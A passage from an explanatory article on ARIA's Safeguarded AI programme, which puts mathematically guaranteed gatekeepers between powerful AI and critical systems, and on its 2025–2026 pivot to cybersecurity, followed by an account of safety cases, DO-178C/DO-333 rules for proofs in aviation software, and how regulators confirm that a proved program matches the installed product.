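The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested these ideas on the largest scale so far. Its *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed and initially directed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to put "gatekeepers" with mathematical guarantees between powerful AI systems and uses such as energy networks and clinical trials. Successful demonstrations might then persuade governments and companies to deploy such systems only with gatekeepers in place.

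ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI models. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying that every leading AI model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so the needed abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA later abandoned the next round of work on physical systems. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

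Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof and starts with cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's ideas was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. According to ARIA, teams will build security-critical software in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks it. ARIA has not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call, and the programme ends in late 2027.

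ARIA says it made this change because AI advanced faster than expected, powerful models became openly available and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The change does not prove that the critics were right about world models, but the programme will now produce much less evidence on whether guarantees can extend to physical systems. Some earlier projects in that area, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing to their planned end. Tegmark's foundation also concentrates on software for now. Tegmark reports that in its work on Signal, people write the specifications and agents write the proofs.

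### Safety cases and certification

Regulators already have a format for combining proofs with other evidence, called a safety case. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with the overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In a safety case for the pump, each row of the first table would be a claim. The evidence would be the proof for one row, laboratory measurements for the motor row, and trials with nurses for the data-entry row. Dalrymple and colleagues value this format because the developer has to state every assumption, which a regulator can then challenge.

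The FDA has recommended since 2014 that makers of infusion pumps submit a safety case. The agency doesn't require a formal proof, and a maker with one would still have to show that nurses can use the pump safely.

Aviation has the most detailed rules for proofs. Airliner software generally has to satisfy a standard called DO-178C, and a 2011 supplement, DO-333, explains how a proof can replace some of the reviews and tests. American and European authorities accept both. The developer must do the following:

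- use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning
- justify that the method never reports a false property as true
- state and justify every assumption behind the analysis
- show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code
- still run some tests on the real flight computer

The fourth condition replaces measuring which parts of the code the tests have run. It addresses a weakness of proofs, since a program can be proved to meet every listed requirement and still do something nobody asked for. Airbus used proofs in place of some unit tests for the A380 before DO-333 existed.

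DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software, even when the software has been proved correct. It requires more evidence when a failure would be more serious. A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, or 114,000 years, which is longer than any test could last. A regulator would therefore accept the proof of the pump's software as strong evidence for its row but wouldn't enter a failure rate of 0.

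These rules could suit AI-written software fairly well. Under DO-178C, a tool needs its own approval only if developers rely on its output without checking it. An AI agent whose code and proofs all go through a trusted checker might not need approval, though the checker would. The rules suit neural networks much less well, because the standard calls for developers to trace code back to requirements, and a single weight in a network doesn't correspond to any requirement.

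A regulator also has to know that the proof applies to the actual product. Dickson asks how anyone could tell that a machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring, with no hidden changes. This is manageable for software. If the theorem is about a binary, as in the xv6 proof, an inspector can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the installed program with that of the proved one. Ammann proposes similar authentication for whole devices, but it depends on hardware that reveals tampering. Someone who uses an AI system over the Internet can't inspect the machine, and has to trust the operator or a secure chip that reports which program is running. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems will need continual inspections. Aircraft operators already have to inspect their aircraft for as long as they fly them.
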